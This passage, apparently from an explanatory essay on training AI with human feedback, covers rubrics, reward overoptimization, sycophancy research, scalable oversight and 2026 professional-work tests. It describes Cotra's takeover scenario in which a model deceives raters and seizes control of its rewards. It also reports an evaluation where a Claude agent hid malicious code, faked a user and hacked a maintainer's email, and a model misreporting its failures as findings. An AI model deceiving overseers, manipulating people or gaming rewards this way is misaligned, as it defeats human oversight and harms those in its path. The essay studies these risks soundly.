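The difference matters because someone who reads an answer can object to a fault that nobody predicted. Suppose an answer explains the law on worn carpets, tells the tenant how to dispute the deduction and mentions that the rules vary. It scores 1.0 on the lawyer's rubric even if it invents a court case or takes six pages to make its point. The lawyer can add a criterion for each of these faults, but only after someone has noticed them. A rubric can also miss unexpected merits, such as a suggestion to look for photographs from the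 day the tenant moved in.

When a person picks the longer of two answers, the choice doesn't show whether they preferred it for its length or its accuracy, so a reward model may learn to favour length when the person cared about accuracy. If a rubric rewards the wrong thing, the developer can find the criterion responsible and change it. Outsiders can also read and criticise a published constitution, which is much harder to do with a million private comparisons.

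Rules can cause harm when a model follows them too strictly. Anthropic's constitution discusses a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when that isn't in the person's interest. The company fears that Claude would learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Explaining a rule's purpose is meant to prevent this, but someone still has to read the conversations to find out whether it works.

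Written standards are weakest where people can recognise quality but can't explain it. One job advertisement in Dzieza's article was for experts in "North American early to mid-teen humor" who could explain jokes in clear, logical language. Many teenagers could pick the funnier of two jokes, but very few could write criteria that a model could use to make the same choice.

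## The case against relying more on human approval

Even where only people can recognise a good answer, training a model on their choices is risky, because the model learns to produce what people approve of, and they sometimes approve of answers that are false or harmful. Some safety researchers therefore think increasing the share of human feedback would be dangerous, especially once models understand the people judging them better than those people understand the models.

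### From human ratings to a takeover

In 2022, Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* described how a company might use existing training methods to build an AI that could transform science. The company would take a model that had learned to predict and imitate, then train it with reinforcement learning on as many kinds of computer work as possible, from programming to business advice. Cotra called this "human feedback on diverse tasks". People would score much of the work, but could use an automatic measure where a good one existed, such as the score in a game.

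In Cotra's story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex this way. Magma wants a model that can carry out long research projects, so Alex learns to plan. It also learns how its own training works, partly because every human rating reveals something about the raters. The raters make predictable mistakes, and when they are wrong about a fact, Alex earns more reward by agreeing with them than by correcting them. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have lost reward for reporting that the Earth goes round the Sun. The strategy that earns the most reward, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", is to behave well wherever raters can tell and to deceive them wherever that earns more reward.

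In the laboratory this does limited harm, as when employees flatter a boss. The danger comes after release, when many copies of Alex do research too fast for anyone to follow, and people can reward only broad results such as rising profits. As the copies gain power, they can eventually get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by pleasing people. Alex may have learned a goal other than reward, but seizing control would help it achieve almost any goal.

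Cotra expected ordinary safety work to fix ordinary problems, such as prejudiced speech, but not to stop a model from playing the training game, which means doing whatever earns the most reward, including deceiving raters. More thoughtful raters would change which deceptions are rewarded, but honesty would earn as much reward as playing the game only if Magma, the company in her scenario, removed every opportunity to gain from deception. Punishing Alex, Magma's model, for a failed attempt to seize power might only teach it to wait for a better chance. An honest model and a skilled player of the game would also pass the same tests, so good test results can't show which one Alex is.

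She thought a takeover more likely than not if companies raced to build the most powerful models they could, this kind of training was enough to build them, and companies took only the most obvious precautions. She assumed the racing and the weak precautions to make the argument clear, without claiming that either was true. Some researchers had suggested to her that training might favour honesty as a simpler strategy, even if deception scored slightly higher. She thought it unwise to rely on training being powerful enough to transform science but too weak to push models towards the higher-scoring deception.

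Training has changed since then. It now includes the diverse tasks. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes reinforcement learning across about a million environments and says it now uses more computing than pretraining on balance. People couldn't score attempts on that scale, so programs and models with rubrics do nearly all the scoring, and the evaluator a model learns to satisfy is usually not a person. Companies also go beyond the most obvious precautions, for example by training models on the reasons for good behaviour.

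Other parts of the story look more realistic than they did in 2022, when Cotra had to argue that models would come to understand their own training. In November 2026, Paul Christiano said that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them, and that they already adjust to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*).

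Christiano was the first author of the 2017 paper in which a simulated robot learned to do backflips, and he later led alignment research at OpenAI. He opened the Hinton Lectures in Toronto by warning of a high risk that AI systems would take over within three years. According to Wells (*Driverless*, 2026), he considers the risk "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A few days after the lectures, he told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that the risk over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%. These are one expert's judgements, though few people know more about training with human feedback.

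Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, described RLHF as a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". They object that training gives a model an incentive to get a high score, which is different from teaching it to help people. Christiano's example was a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge. The software's maintainer stood in its way. The agent hid what it had done, created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code, and hacked the maintainer's email.

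The episode shows that a model may manipulate people who stand between it and its goal, but not that human ratings taught it to. An agent trained only to complete tasks, with a program checking the results, would have had the same reason to deceive the maintainer.

### Why optimising harder can make answers worse

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that better methods could solve from those that RLHF can't fully overcome. The second group includes people's inability to judge difficult work well, how easily a model can mislead them, and the reward hacking that follows from training against an imperfect measure of what they want. The paper recommends combining RLHF with other safeguards.

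Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising against an imperfect substitute for human judgement fails. Collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. They then optimised answers against a small reward model and treated the large model's scores as the answers' true quality.

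The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. Gao and colleagues measured how far this moves the output from the original model's by taking the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for this method is:

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

The gain in true quality followed another formula:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here α is the initial rate at which quality rises, and β reflects how quickly the reward model's errors reduce the gain. The gain peaks when d = α/(2β). If, for illustration, α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 147 answers.

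| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With 60,000 answers to choose from, a third of the gain is lost, although the chosen answer has a higher predicted score than it does with fewer answers. The researchers chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

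For reinforcement learning, the gain was d × (α − β × ln d), which also rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, so training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

More human feedback does help, up to a point. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and beyond that more data improved true quality. Their formula also implies that fresh labels are valuable. If a developer splits reinforcement learning into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each, the final gain rises by β × d × ln k, so four rounds add twice as much as two. This assumes that α and β stay the same across rounds, which the researchers hadn't tested.

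Collecting more comparisons of the same kind, however, brings quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, conclude that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million would therefore raise the gain by about 22%. The divergence that a developer can usefully allow grows with the logarithm itself, so doubling it requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 10,000 to 100 million. The pattern held in tests with up to 300,000 comparisons, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. But a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the labels, and the researchers have not yet tested the rule on human preferences.

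In both studies, the model that stood in for people was correct by definition, so the formulas describe what happens when a reward model misjudges what people would approve of but don't cover cases where people approve of the wrong thing. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may not hold for models that can.

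### When people prefer the wrong answer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. When a user challenged a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer but said they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2.

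All five assistants had been trained on human feedback, so the team looked for a cause in 15,000 of the comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected for Anthropic. The team used GPT-4 to compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness. A statistical model then predicted the human choice from those features and was right 71% of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

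Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people chose. People also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. When Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against the reward model used for Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They got more truthful answers from the same reward model by adding a request for the truth to the conversations it scored, so it could identify more truthful answers but gave truth too little weight by default.

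Training may make errors harder to find, which is more worrying than flattery because flattery is fairly easy to spot once someone looks for it. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had people judge difficult answers in limited time. RLHF made the answers more convincing without making them more accurate, so the judges accepted more wrong ones. The model would have appeared to improve if measured by those judges' approval rate.

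Two studies from November 2026 suggest that human comparisons are a smaller cause of sycophancy than many researchers had assumed. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets and found that the preferred answers were, on average, only somewhat more validating than the rejected ones. The largest differences were often in cases where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

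Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. One test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pressure. Another measured how often it agreed with the user's opinions, and a third how often it validated users or avoided challenging them when they asked for advice. These are the averages for the three models:

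| Test | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase in the last two tests came from imitating example answers. Preference tuning raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. But these were small models trained with DPO or a similar method, so heavy reinforcement learning against a reward model might have a larger effect. The example answers may also pass on human preferences if models trained on human feedback wrote them. Optimizing for approval can also harm a released product, as in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o for being too flattering.

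Yang and colleagues' findings still count against a simple version of the argument. If imitation alone makes a model sycophantic, a developer can't remove the problem by buying fewer comparisons. In five of the nine cases, preference tuning left sycophancy unchanged or slightly reduced it. A developer who knows what to look for could also instruct annotators to penalise sycophancy.

### Helping people judge better

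Many researchers would rather improve human judgment than rely on it less. Their approach, called scalable oversight, uses methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge well unaided. Cotra thought these methods could be safer than ordinary human feedback, but saw no strong evidence that they would reliably stop a model from deceiving its supervisors.

One method is to have a model point out mistakes. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe them. They trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code, on the results. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated flawless. CriticGPT sometimes invented bugs,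 but people working with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did alone.

The critic had itself learned from human judgements of critiques, so it could in principle learn to write criticism that merely sounds right. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) found a related risk when people checked facts in AI answers. Help from an AI made people more accurate, but they trusted it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They judged better when it showed only search results and evidence. The best results came when the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest, which means fewer human judgements.

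In debate, two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that it would be harder to defend a lie than to expose one. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested it on questions about stories that the debaters could read but the judge couldn't. A program confirmed that the debaters' quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time with debate and 60% without it. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

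Those judges lacked information that the debaters had. Supervising a more capable model is harder, because the judge may see all the evidence and still not understand it. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) estimated how often a weaker model could oversee one rated 400 Elo points higher. In chess, a gap that large gives the weaker player about a 9% chance of winning. Oversight succeeded 52% of the time in debate, but only about 10% of the time when the overseer had to find a hidden backdoor in code. Debate did much better than the alternatives, but a 52% success rate is still too low to rely on for controlling a dangerous system.

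Debate also has a theoretical weakness. A dishonest debater can build an argument so complicated that the honest debater can't find the flaw, even knowing the argument is wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a version in which, under certain assumptions, the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent. Their proof is about an idealised debate, so it doesn't show how well human judges would do.

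Weak-to-strong training accepts that the supervisor will make mistakes and asks whether the student can do better than its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used small models in place of people, and trained larger models on the small models' flawed labels. They measured how much of the gap between the two the training closed:

gap recovered = (student trained on weak labels − weak supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

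If the supervisor scores 60%, a student trained on correct labels scores 90%, and one trained on the supervisor's labels scores 75%, training has recovered half the gap. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 reached nearly the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks, as long as training let it keep its confident answers. It did much worse at predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer, which is what a reward model has to do. In that test, ordinary training on weak labels usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

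*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), a later study by Wen and other colleagues, had more success by leaving out the human labels. The team had a model search for a set of labels that were consistent with one another and that it could predict from one another, then trained it on them. On three tasks, including one about common misconceptions, this worked as well as training on correct labels and better than training on crowdworkers' labels. The team also trained a reward model this way and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Both did better than versions trained with human labels. But the method can bring out only ideas the model already has, so it can't discover a developer's personal tastes, such as a liking for poems about the sun.

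If these methods work, they make human judgement safer to rely on but don't necessarily increase its share. In most of them, models do more of the reading and people make fewer but more consequential decisions.

### Whether automatic rewards avoid the problem

People who distrust human approval don't necessarily prefer automatic checks. Cotra thought human feedback was better than fully automatic rewards, but focused on its dangers because many researchers were already worried about automatic rewards and optimistic about human feedback.

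When a program compares a model's answer with a stored number, a wrong answer scores zero, however confident or charming the wording. This is a clear advantage in mathematics and much of programming, where it removes most of the incentive to tell people what they want to hear.

Models can still cheat such checks, and a check on the result does not cover how the model got there. If an agent's task involves other people, lying to them may be the quickest way to succeed, and the program will reward the lie unless someone thought to test for it. A person reading the transcript could object to the fake user on GitHub without having anticipated it.

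Training on automatic checks doesn't necessarily make a model less sycophantic in conversation, either. Two of the models that Yang and colleagues studied had a final stage of RLVR after preference tuning. In OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions rose from 82% to 94% during that stage, a larger increase than preference tuning caused in any of the nine comparisons. In Tülu 3, it rose by less than two points. Two models are too few to show a pattern, but neither result supports the idea that replacing human judges with programs reduces sycophancy.

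Christiano's objection to training models for a high score applies whether the score comes from a program, a rubric or a person. According to Patel's summary, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but no current approach has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence.

Developers could keep some human judgements out of training and use them only to check the result. Training would not reward the model for deceiving these judges, so their judgements would be harder to game than if they were used as a training signal. But this protection weakens with repeated use, because a developer who keeps adjusting the training until the judges are satisfied is also selecting for their approval, though more slowly.

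## Which capabilities depend on human feedback

How much human feedback AI companies will need depends on which abilities models get from it. If feedback only makes a model's answers more polite, and the model learns everything else from other training, a company can manage with little. If models can't learn professional work without human feedback, companies will need more as they run out of tasks that a program can mark.

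The evidence supports a rough sorting:

| Main source of the ability | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Factual knowledge, languages, answering exam questions, the basic methods of reasoning |
| Rewards that a program can check | Solving mathematics problems reliably, competitive programming, fixing bugs that tests can detect |
| Human judgement | Tone, writing, knowing when to refuse, handling vague requests, professional documents, research judgement |

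People still define what counts as good for the abilities in the last row, even when a model does the scoring with a rubric. These abilities therefore need human input in the broad sense, but not always human feedback in the narrow sense.

### Knowledge and the LIMA experiment

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model's exam results before and after RLHF. Its average score on the multiple-choice parts was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. The researchers concluded that GPT-4's ability to pass exams came mainly from pretraining. That seems right for knowledge, but the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter, so the comparison couldn't show whether RLHF had made the model's explanations clearer or its essays better.

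*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested how little post-training a model needs. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 example answers, without using human preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's reply as equal or better 65% of the time against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4.

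The researchers saw this as strong support for their "superficial alignment hypothesis", that post-training mainly teaches a model which style and format to use. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to teach these.

The 43% includes ties, and crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's reply the other 57% of the time. LIMA relied on more human judgement than "1,000 examples" suggests. The researchers took 400 of the examples from top-rated answers on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on each other's replies. They wrote another 200 answers themselves in a uniform tone. They also chose the final version of the model by hand, because the usual statistical measure of fit didn't track the quality of its answers.

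Later work has narrowed the hypothesis. A few good examples can teach a model to answer like an assistant, but they don't make it reliable at mathematics. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model were trained on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or questions that require combining several facts. They did far better at that task than a copy trained on LIMA's examples. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) accepts that much of the difference between a pretrained model and a chatbot lies in a narrow set of stylistic words, but presents evidence that reasoning may be less superficial.

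### What RLHF adds and what it costs

LIMA compared finished products that differed in many ways besides RLHF. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) ran a more controlled comparison in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. In one of their tests, models learned to summarise Reddit posts and then had to summarise news articles. The models trained with RLHF did better on unfamiliar material than those trained only on examples, and their advantage grew as the material became less like the training data.

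However, RLHF reduced the variety of answers. When an RLHF model answered the same prompt several times, its answers were much more alike than those of a model trained only on examples. This is a drawback for a novelist who wants ten different openings. It can also hamper later training with GRPO, because near-identical attempts will usually all pass or all fail.

RLHF can also make a model's confidence less reliable. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after post-training. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, lists poorer calibration and loss of variety as possible drawbacks of RLHF.

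Developers can recover some of the variety. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty to the usual one. On summaries of Reddit posts, this increased output diversity by about 18% in a 1-billion-parameter model and 14% in a 3-billion-parameter one. Both models are small, and developers have to balance the extra variety against how much people like the answers.

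Automatic checks can also narrow a model's output. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) is about this problem in models trained on checkable tasks. The likely cause is hard optimisation towards a single score, whether people or programs supply it. Replacing human judges with programs therefore won't necessarily make a model's output more varied.

### What checkable rewards add

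RLVR clearly raises scores in mathematics and programming. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether it gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They measured pass@k, the fraction of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt:

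pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a pretrained model has a 5% chance of solving problem A and a 5% chance of solving problem B. After RLVR, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. With one attempt at each, its average success rate rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts at each, the pretrained model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model averages about 50% because it almost certainly solves A but never B.

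Yue and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The RLVR versions solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the versions without RLVR caught up and then solved more. On one mathematics benchmark, a pretrained model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its RLVR version when each had 128 attempts.

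With that many attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck. The researchers therefore took the hardest questions each model could solve from a set of school mathematics problems and read the reasoning behind its correct answers. The pretrained model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of its 25 questions, and the RLVR model to 23 of its 25. The pattern was similar on programming tasks, where a lucky guess hardly ever passes every test.

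RLVR is still useful, because most people ask a question once and don't want to search 128 replies for the good one. But the results suggest that RLVR mostly brought out methods these models had already learned in pretraining.

GRPO cannot learn from problems that the model never solves, which helps explain the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the right sequence of tasks can take a model beyond its starting abilities. This is plausible because a model that has mastered easier problems may begin to solve harder ones occasionally, and training can build on those successes.

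Yue and colleagues also found that imitating a stronger model's solutions expanded the range of problems a model could solve. This partly supports the argument made by sellers of expert data. The company with the strongest model has no better model to imitate, so any methods its model lacks must come from people or from better reinforcement learning. But nobody could have supplied the solutions to the open mathematics problems that AI solved in 2026, and it is unclear how much RLVR contributed to those solutions.

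### Whether training on mathematics improves other work

If skills learned on checkable tasks spread widely, companies might need human judgement for very little. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined more than 20 open models trained for reasoning in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* Most of the models that had become good at mathematics had not improved in other fields. Skills transferred better in models trained with reinforcement learning than in those trained by imitation.

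These models differed in many ways, so the team also ran a controlled experiment. They started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion parameters, and used only mathematics problems. One copy imitated a larger model's worked solutions, after the team had discarded those with wrong answers. Another copy trained with GRPO and received a reward for each correct answer. The researchers then gave both copies three groups of four tests:

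| Average score (%) | Pretrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning (science, programming, planning, medicine) | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores it lists average 51.0.)

Both copies of the model improved at other kinds of reasoning, but imitation badly damaged performance on tasks such as following instructions and answering questions in a conversation. Huan and colleagues found that the imitating model had drifted much further from its starting point. A model in reinforcement learning trains on its own answers, so it can improve with smaller changes than a model that has to copy someone else's text word by word.

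About 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning on the last group came from a single test of conversational questions, where the score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. The starting score may have been low partly because the pretrained model didn't reply in the expected format. On the test of following instructions, the score rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%. None of the 12 tests measured tone, good writing or sensible refusals, so the experiment provides no evidence that training on mathematics improves them.

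The damage from imitation isn't inevitable. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes much of it to training on one fixed wording of the instructions. When the wording varied and the examples included worked reasoning, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified, shallow model, that imitation carries over to new kinds of question if the methods they require are common enough in the training examples. Both results make the choice of examples more important than Huan and colleagues' experiment suggests. Where people write the examples, that choice is a form of human input.

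Models trained on both preferences and checkable tasks provide better evidence about the abilities that matter most here. In Tülu 3 and DeepSeek-R1, training on preferences improved chat quality much more than training on checkable tasks did, though R1's preferences came from a model.

A lead in one checkable field doesn't always carry over to another. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* uses scales that combine the results of many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. The gap is small, and the two companies train their models differently. Still, if mathematics taught a general skill that mattered more than practice in each field, the best model at mathematics would probably also lead in software engineering.

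### Tone, refusals and vague requests

Nobody has found a program that can check whether a condolence letter is kind or a short story is worth reading. Companies therefore train models for these qualities using preferences, either from people or from models that imitate people's judgement. The evidence that this works has a weakness because the tests also consist of preferences. A model trained to win comparisons will usually win more of them, even if a careful reader wouldn't think its prose had improved.

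A model needs more than a handful of examples to learn to refuse harmful requests reliably. LIMA's training set included only 13 toxic or malicious requests with careful replies. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it did worst when that intent was implicit. A company with millions of users would need a much lower failure rate.

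People have to decide which requests a model should refuse, since no program can discover whether a chatbot should discuss lethal doses with a nurse. Once they have decided, they can often write the rule down and let a model apply it, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. Training models on when to refuse therefore relies less on human feedback than it used to, and more on written rules.

Vague requests are harder to cover with rules. If someone pastes in a report and asks a model to "make it better", whether the model should guess what they want or reply with a question depends on the person and the report. InstructGPT learned from people's rankings how to handle open-ended requests, but current models still do worst on open-ended work in some of the most careful tests of professional ability.

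### Professional work in 2026

In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with an experienced colleague's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, GPT-5.2's work matched or beat the colleague's in about 70% of comparisons. Towards AI's *TAI #183* called the result a breakthrough but said the test should cover a far wider variety of work and more multi-stage tasks.

The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to complete freelance projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that the index counts the projects in which judges consider the model's work at least as good as the professional's. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best model passed 2.5% of projects in October 2025 and 16.1% in July 2026.

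In late 2025, the best scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, recorded within a few months of each other, were about 70% and 2.5%, though the two tests use much the same criterion. The choice of tasks explains most of the gap. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects, including animation, architecture and 3D design, and the model has to do the whole job. Epoch AI concluded in a February 2026 report that tests of economically valuable work use tasks that are too self-contained to indicate full automation. A high score on GDPval therefore doesn't show that models have learned all they need from experts, and taste may have little to do with the low scores on the Remote Labor Index.

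Epoch AI has also tested six models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the criteria they would apply to an employee. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

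The models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at those that needed judgement. Given many examples of Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

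In November, Hong (2026) reported on six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, but two of the Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would probably not have helped much. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* nevertheless advertises "professional outputs that match industry standards".

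A different set of tasks can reverse the ranking. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy. Their test has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and law. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite weak results in software engineering. Professional work is too varied for one score to show which skills a model lacks.

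In software, programs can check part of the work. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a test of whether the people who maintain a project would accept a model's changes. More than 20 maintainers of open-source software built the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The grading covers correctness, but also style, the quality of the model's own tests and whether the model changed only what it needed to.

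In June 2026, Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7%, according to Anthropic's figures in Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0 in October, and Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. The two sets of tasks differ, so these figures don't measure progress, but they suggest that the best models still often write code that a maintainer would send back.

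Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that hidden tests and a rubric written by the benchmark's maintainers grade the changes, so the maintainers don't read every attempt. If that grading is sound, a company could train on similar tasks without paying anyone to compare answers. Epoch didn't have enough information to judge the quality of that version of the benchmark.

### Other explanations for a weak score

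A model may do poorly at work no program can check because it lacks knowledge, handles its tools badly or loses track of a long task, so a weak score doesn't establish that it has had too little human feedback. Each of these problems may need a different remedy.

Models also do badly at some work that programs can measure. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test in which AI agents had to invent a new training method. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of the performance gains from a method that people had recently published and the agents had never seen, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents had a number to aim at, so the lack of an automatic check can't be the whole reason models do badly at some work.

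Some failures in professional work are also basic. A reader's comment below Hong and colleagues' article breaks down the failures on an early round of the Remote Labor Index. In 45.6% of them, the work was below a professional standard, and an expert may be needed to judge that. But 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files, and a program can often detect a missing or broken file.

Giving a model written standards isn't always enough. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page reports a test of whether models follow a company's policies while doing office work, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 52.3%. Surge gains from showing that models need more training data. But the model already had the rules, so practice at following them might help more than collecting more human preferences.

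Knowing that a model has improved also isn't enough to identify the cause. Epoch dropped one chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Experts' comparisons could have led to that improvement, but so could rubrics, better pretraining or practice in simulated workplaces.

The case for human feedback is strongest where experts can recognise a fault but would struggle to define it in advance. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) found the model often as good as an expert but uneven, and thought its remaining gaps were harder to describe because they were no longer simple errors or hallucinations. Such gaps are hard to cover with a rubric, but a reward model trained on designers' choices between pairs of charts, for example, might learn to detect unclear ones.

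A company could test whether this would work better than the alternatives by training copies of the same model, each at the same total cost. One copy would learn from designers' comparisons, another from a rubric and a third from more examples of good charts. Designers who had supplied none of the training data would then judge the results. The tests of professional work in 2026 compared finished models, so they can't show which of these training methods works best.

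## Whether AI judges can replace human judges

An AI judge could replace the designers who compare charts or the contractors who compare chatbot replies. Developers already use such judges widely. One chose the less harmful answers in Constitutional AI, and models usually do the grading when developers use rubrics. Whether companies must keep buying human comparisons depends on how closely an AI judge's choices match people's, and on how the differences affect the model being trained.

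### Putting a model in the annotator's place

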